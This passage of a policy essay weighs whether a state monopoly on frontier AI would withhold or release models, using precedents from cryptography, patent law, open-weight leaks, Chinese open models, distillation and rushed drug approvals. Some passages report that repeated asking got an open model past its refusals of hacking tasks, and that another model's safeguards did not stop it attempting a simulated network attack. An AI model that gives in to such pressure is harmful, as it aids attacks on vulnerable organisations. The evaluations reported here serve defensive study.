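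In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the errors within ten years, and in May 2000 he did. By then the military could deny the signal to an enemy in a particular region, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide. Europe was also planning its own satellite system. GPS is a hopeful precedent in one respect, since the military lifted the restriction after developing a better safeguard. But the 100-metre error was a nuisance that users could correct with signals from a radio station, and nobody would have a similar way to recover the abilities of a withheld model.

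A state developer can avoid all this pressure by keeping its model secret, because people can't ask for something they have never heard of. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out a practical form of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ didn't tell the public until 1997, but its lead lasted only about four years. American researchers published the general idea in 1976 and a practical method in 1977, and their version became a foundation of secure communication on the internet.

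A state could keep a frontier model secret for a while, though its data centres would be hard to hide. Anthropic instead publicised the dangers of its Mythos model, which helped create demand for it. One American official complained to Axios that the company was using the model "to find friendly ears in the government".

The well-known cases are probably a biased sample, since a technology that a government is still hiding can't appear in the table. AI is also advancing much faster than any of these technologies did. If other developers can match a model within a year, as Anthropic expected with Mythos, a government that kept its model to itself for a decade would spend most of that time withholding something people could get elsewhere.

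### Laws that push public laboratories to share

A public AI laboratory in the United States might have to share its work by default. In the late 1970s the federal government owned about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5% of them. Universities and small companies complained that useful inventions were going unused, and politicians worried about competition from Japan. The government had neglected the patents more than it had deliberately withheld them. The 5% figure exaggerates that neglect, because many of the patents covered inventions that military contractors had chosen not to keep.

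Congress responded with several laws. The Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980 required the larger federal laboratories to set up offices to move technology to outside users. The Bayh-Dole Act, passed the same year, let universities and small businesses own the inventions they made with federal money. A 1986 law made technology transfer part of every federal laboratory scientist's and engineer's job, gave inventors a share of the royalties, and let government-run laboratories sign research agreements with companies. In 1989 Congress extended this permission to contractor-run federal laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons.

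None of these laws would force a laboratory to hand over a secret or dangerous model. The weapons laboratories still keep bomb designs to themselves, and Congress could exempt an AI developer completely. But the laws show that legislators usually expect publicly funded laboratories to share their work. A director who wanted to publish a model could cite a legal duty and perhaps a royalty, while one who wanted to withhold it would need an exemption or a secrecy order. These rules would apply by default to the national laboratories that Schneier and Sanders propose.

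### When withholding does harm

About 50 organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months of Anthropic's limited release. If a government had kept the model to itself, most of those flaws would have stayed in place, and attackers with a similar model could later have found them.

The details matter a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose important software contains 12,000 flaws that only a model like this can find, and trusted defenders with access can fix 1,000 a month. Suppose also that attackers will build or steal a similar model after a year, but a public release would give them one immediately.

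| Policy | Flaws left when attackers get such a model |
|---|---|
| Release it to everyone immediately | 12,000 |
| Give it to trusted defenders immediately | 0 |
| Give it to trusted defenders after six months | 6,000 |
| Keep it unused | 12,000 |

In this example, withholding the model is as bad as giving it to everyone, because defenders gain no time to prepare in either case. Withholding looks better if attackers are many years away, or if the trusted defenders are likely to leak the model. The example also assumes that defenders can fix whatever they find. Anthropic says that defenders are now held back by checking and repairing flaws, not by finding them, and the Swiss regulator warned about the same limit. Beyond some point, giving more organisations access would add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws and raise the risk of a leak.

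An intelligence agency also has a reason to leave software flaws unrepaired, because it can use them to spy, as the National Security Agency did with the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue. If a state developer shared its best model only with intelligence agencies and the military, the public might get less protection than it got from Anthropic, which wanted its partners to fix the flaws they found.

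The losses from withholding a model go beyond security. Mythos 5 was also better than its predecessor at biology and health care, and Anthropic has since opened Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists. Tyler Cowen, an economist who advises Anthropic, wrote in The Free Press that restrictions like the June order could cripple AI progress. That seems too strong for an order that lasted less than three weeks. But officials can see an accident more easily than they can count the patients who would have benefited from a faster discovery, so they will probably tend to withhold models for too long.

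Withholding a model also gives power to whoever decides who gets access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios, and those that got it could offer security services that others couldn't match. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the launch partners. Reddie worries that companies in this position become gatekeepers for important technology while also having commercial interests.

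A government in the same position would have fewer commercial interests but more ways to use the power. Axios reports that the Trump administration already treats access to frontier models as a way to influence its allies. At home, a government could give a model to friendly companies while making companies that criticize it wait, and it could cite national security instead of explaining its choices. An independent body with published criteria would reduce this danger, whether the developer was public or private. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might be the best long-term home for its large security projects.

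Much of this case against withholding depends on the model doing what its users want. If testers find signs that a model is misaligned, letting hospitals, allies or the government itself use it could spread the danger. The safest choice might then be to leave it switched off, and the developer would have to refuse the agencies that fund its work.

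## Could a national monopoly stop open-weight release?

A developer can reverse almost any decision about a model except the decision to publish its weights. Anthropic was able to shut off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order in June 2026 because customers could use the model only through servers. If the company had published the weights, it could not have shut off the copies people had already downloaded. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that people can keep running a version with a dangerous flaw, and that nobody can make them install a fix.

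Publishing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easy to remove. A company that sells access can screen requests with a separate program and ban people who abuse the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the screening program and train it further until it stops refusing. Often the extra training isn't even necessary. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested DeepSeek's open model V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking a few more times.

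The strongest argument for withholding weights is that a government can always publish them later but cannot take them back once they are out. If it withholds them wrongly, it loses some months of benefits. So it makes sense to wait when the danger is uncertain, even if release would probably be harmless. But a national monopoly would prevent open-weight release only if nobody else, at home or abroad, published a comparable model.

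### What the government could forbid at home

The monopoly law would itself prevent much open-weight release, because people barred from training frontier models would have no frontier weights to publish. The government could enforce the law by controlling computing power. Inspectors can find large training runs because each needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on this visibility when it required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

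The right threshold is hard to choose. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a seventeenth of Biden's threshold. Kimi K2.5 still scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, against 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. A threshold low enough to cover such a model would also cover more research that is harmless.

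The government could also keep its methods secret, and a monopoly would make this easier because it would employ most of the country's experts. American courts enforce secrecy agreements with government staff. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without the agency's approval.

The government has a much harder time silencing people who never signed a secrecy agreement. The main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which the government reads as making information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from library books. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with no access to secrets, pieced together the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews for an article in *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine. The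 Department of Energy sued, and in March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish the article.

The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The government had delayed publication by about six months, and no higher court decided whether the Atomic Energy Act could constitutionally be used this way.

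In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that a law classifying AI research would run into the same difficulty. A ban on publication is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to convince a judge that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That would be difficult for a paper on training methods, which might contribute to a dangerous model only years later.

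### Are weights speech?

The government has a better chance of banning the publication of weights. The main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department treated encryption as a munition and refused to let him publish the program or his paper about it. He sued, and in 1996 a district court ruled that computer code was speech.

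An appeals court agreed in 1999, but only about source code, which programmers write and read to explain ideas to each other. It left open the question of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court issued a new one. Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the ruling therefore has no legal force, although other courts have followed its reasoning.

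Rozenshtein argues that weights resemble object code. Even an expert can't learn what a model does by reading billions of numbers, and people share them mainly so that a computer can run them. Mark and Scher agree, but think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms used in training. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others have told the government that courts might protect weights too. Even if courts did, a ban might survive. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it.

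A national monopoly would weaken one part of Rozenshtein's argument. He accepts that people may have a constitutional right to use AI models, but replies that most people can use them through a company's servers without needing the weights. If a state developer kept its best model to itself and the law also stopped Americans from downloading foreign ones, Americans could no longer use a comparable model either way.

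The government could probably keep model weights secret but not the ideas behind them, and anyone who read about those ideas could build a similar model more cheaply.

Export controls add little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that put the weights of certain closed models under export control but exempted published weights. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to many foreign customers, but could have published them without one. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Congress could pass a version without the exemption, but it would have to do so before the weights were published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them.

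### Leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had the weights. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next generation. LLaMA was very weak by today's standards, so the leak did little obvious harm, but it showed how quickly weights can spread.

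Meta had sent its weights to many outsiders, which a state developer wouldn't need to do. Suppose 20 people could copy a state model's weights, and each had a 0.5% chance per year of leaking them or having them stolen. The chance of at least one leak would be about 10% in one year and 39% over five years. With 200 such people, it would be 63% in the first year. These figures are invented, but they show why a government that wants to withhold a model for years has to restrict access very tightly. Secrecy rules and a strong motive to keep a secret are not always enough, as the theft of the National Security Agency's hacking tools showed.

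A thief might not publish stolen weights. A foreign intelligence service would probably prefer to keep them for itself, though that would be dangerous in other ways. A disgruntled employee, or someone who believed the public had a right to the model, would be more likely to publish them.

### Open models from China

Chinese companies, which an American monopoly could not control, publish the strongest open models. The leading ones in 2026 have been Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Google and OpenAI have also published weights, but for weaker models than the ones they sell. If a monopoly had stopped all American releases in 2026, the best open models would still have been available.

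Several organisations estimate how far open models trail the best closed ones. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's measurements since 2025. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both test hacking ability. CAISI also measured general ability in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis, combines 17 tests.

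| Estimate | What it covers | Open models are behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
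| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability grew slightly between 2025 and 2026, while UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025. Open models look better on public tests, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have already seen, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate for real work.

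How Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, compares with American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a joint test of its hacking ability. They gave models 41 flaws in the program that runs code inside the Chrome browser. On average, the strongest American models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did this with none of them.

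The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to break into. Even so, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone has given it a way into the network.

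The gap in ability can also grow even if the gap in months doesn't. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that the model is about six months behind, closer than earlier Chinese models were, but adds that more progress now happens each month. UK AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

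### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, helps open developers keep up. In March 2023, soon after LLaMA leaked, a Stanford team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them. This turned a model that only continued text into a usable chatbot.

Distillation lets a follower skip much of the trial and error. To teach a model to solve hard problems, a leading developer may run millions of attempts and reward the few that succeed. A follower can collect solutions from the leader's finished model, ideally with the reasoning written out, and train on those. The follower still needs a good model to start from, and the copy is usually worse than the original at tasks that the collected answers don't cover.

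Distillation may be one reason Kimi K3 did poorly with the hardest attacks. Mowshowitz considers the model "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its gap with those models. It is plausible that American models refuse most requests to write such attacks, so a model trained on their outputs gets few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards against misuse also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open models.

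The US government had done little about distillation by the autumn of 2026. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from their technology without a licence. In July officials were weighing milder measures, such as security warnings and limits on government purchases. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had neither listed the open-weight developers nor announced a comprehensive policy on distillation.

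In October, Anthropic, acting on its own, reported industrial-scale attempts to extract its models' abilities and reasoning. It also stopped users from editing conversation history, a practice that had helped some of them obtain the reasoning. Such measures make copying harder, but a company can't stop it completely, because someone could still train on the answers that honest customers receive.

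A state monopoly that served no outsiders would have an advantage, because nobody could distil its model. For example, if Chinese developers were six months behind with distillation and would be a year behind without it, withholding the model would add six months to the lead, though nobody knows the true figure. The advantage would shrink as ministries, allies and companies gained access.

### The same ability gets cheaper every year

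Better training methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. In 2024, using models from 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this amount had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Their main estimate is close to a threefold fall each year, and the range runs from about a fivefold fall to a little less than a twofold one.

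Epoch AI's newer figures are consistent with this. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch's index. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, scores 141 and took less than a quarter as many operations. Comparing the two models gives a 1.8-fold yearly fall in the operations needed, but the true rate was higher because a model that only matched GPT-4 would have needed even fewer than gpt-oss-120b.

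If a model costs $1 billion to train today, the cost of matching it later would be roughly as follows.

| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | $556 million | $171 million | $53 million |
| Threefold | $333 million | $37 million | $4 million |
| Fivefold | $200 million | $8 million | $0.3 million |

At first the government would only have to watch the few companies that can spend $1 billion on a model. If the cost of training a model with the same abilities fell threefold each year, the government would have to watch every start-up with $37 million after three years, and after five years many universities and some criminal groups could afford the training run. The law would also have to keep covering an ability long after it was no longer at the frontier, since a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after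 a better one appears.

The table leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final training run. It also leaves out falling chip prices, which would make policing even harder. A monopoly that kept its discoveries secret could slow the fall in training costs for everyone else. But METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI may be speeding up that fall, and researchers outside the monopoly would keep publishing their methods.

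Running a model is cheaper than training one. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier. So if a government failed to stop a model's publication, it could hardly stop people from using it.

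### What public developers do with their weights

Public developers have usually published their models' weights when they have had the choice. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters that they built with federal money. They published its weights, training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), Schneier and Sanders recommend Apertus as an example for Canada and estimate that it is a year or two behind the leading commercial models.

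Other state-funded projects have also released their models' weights. France provided the supercomputer for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international group of researchers published in 2022. A research institute of the Abu Dhabi government published Falcon 180B in 2023, and in January 2025 Spain published ALIA-40B, which a public supercomputing centre had trained. None of these was the most capable model of its day, so publishing them carried little risk. The record also leaves out any model that a military or intelligence agency has built in secret. It is therefore good evidence of what public research institutions prefer, but it is of little use for predicting what a government would do with a model it considered dangerous.

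Publicly funded developers have reasons to prefer open-weight release. Taxpayers paid for the model, and academics build careers on work that others can use. Schneier and Sanders want public AI to be infrastructure, like roads or water, with democratic oversight of how it works. A small country also gains influence if others build on its model, and American laws on technology transfer would push a public laboratory toward open release.

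A commercial developer at the frontier has a strong reason to keep its weights secret, because it sells access to its models. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, other companies could sell access to the same model for little more than the cost of running it. Companies behind the leaders often publish their weights for commercial reasons, such as winning users, so ending commercial development would stop those releases. But it would also remove one of the main reasons the most capable weights stay secret today, because a public developer would have no profit motive to withhold them.

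The US government, which would run an American monopoly, has been friendly to open weights. In August 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release but exempted open ones, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports that the review covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that the government might add open models after a jump in their abilities. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects that a developer should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it publishes the weights.

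Industry has lobbied hard for openness. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that 77 organisations had signed a letter supporting it that summer, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon. Nvidia, which hosted the letter, has a commercial interest in openness because it sells chips to people who run models. Just Security makes a strategic argument, warning that shutting down American open models probably wouldn't slow China, but would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese ones. A president whose government owned the country's only frontier developer would hear the same argument, and could respond by releasing the developer's weights.

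A national monopoly would also have to keep its models' weights secret through every change of government. If one administration publishes them, later ones can't make them secret again.

### Is a delay worth having?

A monopoly that can't prevent open release may still postpone it. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. If trusted defenders repaired 1,000 software flaws a month, as in the earlier invented example, a four-month gap would let them repair 4,000 and a seven-month gap 7,000. That assumes the state lets defenders use its model.

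Defenders also have to get their repairs to users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Firefox's developers had already published the fixes, so the model could work backwards from the changes to the flaw. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A few months would probably help less against biological weapons, because vaccine factories and systems for detecting new diseases take years to build.

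Open weights help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different organisations, because a software company can adopt a new model far sooner than most hospitals.

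Openness has other benefits that a state monopoly would find hard to replace. Someone who runs an open model doesn't have to send private data to anyone, and no company or government can switch it off the way Fable was switched off for its users. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which UK AISI does in some of its safety work. Open models would also give people outside the government some protection if the government misused its own models.

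Seger and colleagues recommend intermediate steps, such as releasing a model in stages and giving researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary users get. They also say some models will be too risky to publish "at least initially", which leaves room to publish them later, once society has better defences. A state developer could likewise publish a model once a foreign open model could already do the same dangerous things. Publishing it then would add little risk of misuse and would give people an alternative to Chinese models. But the government would have to test the foreign model carefully. If it had judged Kimi K3 by its skill at building websites, it could have mistakenly published a model far more dangerous than K3.

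## Do public agencies approve risky technology when politicians are in a hurry?

A public AI developer would have no sales targets, but it would answer to politicians, who sometimes want a result by a particular date. Medicine offers the best record of how public agencies act under that pressure, because governments have approved risky drugs and vaccines for decades and researchers have counted the injuries afterwards. Private companies made most of these products, but the officials who approved them earned nothing from sales.

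### Polio vaccine, 1955

On 12 April 1955 researchers at the University of Michigan announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. Manufacturers made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde, so it was safe only if they killed all the virus. The US government licensed it within hours, as *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’* recounts. The government's advisers had discussed the licences for only about two and a half hours.

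Almost everyone wanted a quick decision. Nearly 58,000 Americans had come down with polio in 1952, the summer polio season was weeks away, and the charity that had paid for the trial had already ordered $9 million worth of vaccine.

The government relaxed its checks as production expanded. Two companies supplied the vaccine for the trial, and the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government each tested it. Manufacturers also had to make several consecutive batches without live virus. After licensing, the government dropped that rule and relied mainly on the companies' own tests. Before licensing, Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had found live virus in samples from Cutter Laboratories, a family company in California. She told her superiors, but the government granted the licence anyway.

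About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine in mid-April, and about 120,000 of the doses contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths, including people who caught polio from vaccinated children. Cutter recalled the vaccine on 27 April.

Haste was only one cause of the accident. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's history of the case, notes that manufacturers did not fully understand how to kill the virus. But another month would have given the government time to test Cutter's batches itself. A year's delay would have been much worse than the accident, since polio cases fell by about four-fifths in the two years after licensing.

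### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 government scientists identified a new flu virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic and had infected more than 200 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes the response from the inside. David Sencer ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which proposed the vaccination campaign, and lost his job soon after it ended, so the account is partly a defence.

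On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating the population, though one wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead. Three days later the CDC proposed making enough for everyone, arguing in a memo that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford, who was running for election that year, announced the campaign on 24 March after meeting with well-known scientists.

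There was a practical reason to hurry. Companies grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, as they did every year. After that, they could not have restarted production for several months.

Because of the roosters, the government had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, but it could have stored the doses and waited to see whether the virus spread. In their 1978 review for the health secretary, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. Vaccination began in October, although no further outbreak had appeared, and nobody had agreed in advance what evidence would make the government stop.

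The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks against a pandemic that never came. The government halted it on 16 December because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the extra risk as about ten cases per million vaccinations, which implies roughly 450 extra cases.

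More testing would probably not have revealed this risk. The government had run the largest flu vaccine trials yet, but even a trial of 10,000 vaccinated people would have had only about a 10% chance of including one extra case. Sencer and Millar still think it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. That is a good reason to have made the vaccine in March, but a weaker reason to have given it to millions of people in October.

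### Two Covid treatments, 2020

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, can authorise an unapproved treatment in an emergency if it "may be effective" and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. This is a much lower standard than normal approval requires. On 28 March 2020 the FDA used this power to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with Covid. President Trump had begun promoting the drug nine days earlier.

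The FDA had laboratory results and a few small studies, but no large randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. The British RECOVERY trial soon provided one. Among 1,561 patients who received hydroxychloroquine, 27% died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received only usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the drug clearly had no large benefit. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, eleven weeks after granting it.

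In August the FDA was considering whether to authorise convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from recovered patients, as a Covid treatment. Senior government scientists thought the evidence was too weak. On 22 August Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying Covid treatments and vaccines until after the election. The agency authorised plasma the next day, on the eve of the Republican convention.

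The evidence came from patients who had all received plasma. Among those whose plasma had few antibodies, 13.7% died within a week, compared with 8.9% of those whose plasma had many. That is a relative fall of 35%, or about five fewer deaths per 100 patients. FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn told the public that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients, and corrected himself a day later.

The RECOVERY trial later gave plasma to half of more than 11,500 patients, and 24% of patients died in each group. Most patients tolerated plasma well, so the authorisation probably injured few people. But around half a million Americans received it in the first year, most of them outside trials that could have shown sooner whether it worked.

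### Two times the FDA held out

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who had been at the agency for a month, decided the safety data were inadequate, which restarted the 60-day period. She did this repeatedly as the company contacted her and her superiors about 50 times.

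Kelsey was worried about thalidomide before she knew it caused birth defects. The data were poor, and reports of nerve damage then led her to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 a German doctor linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, several of them because the company had given doctors samples to try on patients. The pressure on Kelsey came from a company, so her case shows more about resisting companies than about resisting politicians.

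The FDA came under political pressure in the autumn of 2020, when Trump wanted a Covid vaccine before the November election. Peter Marks, its head of vaccines, had said in August that he would resign if the agency approved one without proof that it worked. The FDA then drafted guidance asking companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the last dose, because serious vaccine side effects usually appear within six weeks.

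The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month standard anyway, in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November, when it had enough follow-up data. The advisers met in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day.

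The eleven-day wait did harm, because Covid was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day. But Pfizer had few doses at first, so starting earlier would have protected a limited number of people, and distrust of a rushed vaccine could have done more harm than the wait.

### What made the difference

| Decision | Standard published beforehand | Advisers met in public | Did officials resist the pressure? |
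|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | Yes, but weaker than in the trial | No | No |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | No rule for stopping | Yes | No |
| Hydroxychloroquine, 2020 | Only "may be effective" | No | No |
| Plasma, 2020 | Only "may be effective" | No | No |
| Thalidomide, 1960–62 | Only a general duty to show safety | No | Yes |
| Covid vaccines, 2020 | Two months of follow-up | Yes | Yes |

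A specific standard helped in 2020 because anyone could check whether the FDA had kept to it. The standard "may be effective" gave officials much less to cite when the president wanted a treatment authorised. Outside advisers were less reliable than a specific standard. The advisers in 1976 met openly but mostly shared the CDC's view, and the one adviser who wanted to stockpile the vaccine could not make the government reconsider.

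Kelsey had neither a precise standard nor public advisers, but the law let her restart the review period by finding an application incomplete. Marks could not have stopped a determined president, but he would have warned the public that something was wrong by resigning. A threat to resign works only if the official is well known and willing to lose the job. Rick Bright, who led the agency that requested authorisation for hydroxychloroquine, complained that his superiors removed him that April for resisting wider use of the drug.

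The vaccine makers also helped resist political pressure. On 8 September nine of them promised to apply for approval only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They needed customers to trust the product, so in this case their commercial interest favored caution.

These six cases are famous partly because some of them went badly, so they can't show how often political pressure leads to a bad approval. The deadline studies cover hundreds of more ordinary decisions.

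### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until the 1990s, drug companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, complained that the FDA was too slow. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the FDA promised in return to meet deadlines. It now aims to decide most applications within ten months, or six for urgent drugs. The FDA can still refuse a drug, but approving it settles the application, while refusing it or asking for more data can bring complaints from companies, patients and Congress.

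*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA drug approvals bunched up just before review deadlines. Companies later withdrew some drugs for safety reasons, and the odds of this were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The ranges are wide because few drugs had these problems.

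Difficult drugs might both take longer to review and turn out to be more dangerous. FDA staff also disputed the data and found no significant link in their own analysis. In 2012, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and other colleagues used more data to compare drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved just after it, which should have been about as difficult to review. They again found more safety problems among the drugs approved just before the deadline. They suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion, when reviewers deal with remaining doubts and write warnings for doctors.

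*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) found a similar result for 222 newer drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety problems as the others (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). But drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many as those with longer reviews, so a quick decision is not necessarily careless. Easy cases may need little time, and the danger may come from making reviewers finish difficult ones by a fixed date.

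Deadlines can still do more good than harm. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by bringing good drugs to them sooner. They estimated that patients lost no more than 56,000 years to drugs that companies later withdrew. A deadline for a frontier model would be harder to justify if one bad release could cause a catastrophe, because many small benefits might not outweigh it.

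Public ownership would not remove this problem, since the FDA has no product to sell but still faces deadlines from an agreement that Congress approved. OpenAI's testers faced a similar problem when they had days instead of months, although OpenAI chose its own launch dates.

### The Pentagon's timetable for AI

The US defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has set unusually tight deadlines for AI. In a strategy memo dated 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to get the latest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and to make a vendor's ability to meet that deadline a main criterion for buying its models (Department of War, 2026). He also chose seven AI projects, each with a first demonstration due within six months, and told officials to report monthly on deployment speed.

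Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the obstacles to remove, along with data-sharing rules, contracting and hiring. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not in a statute. When Hegseth presented the strategy, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

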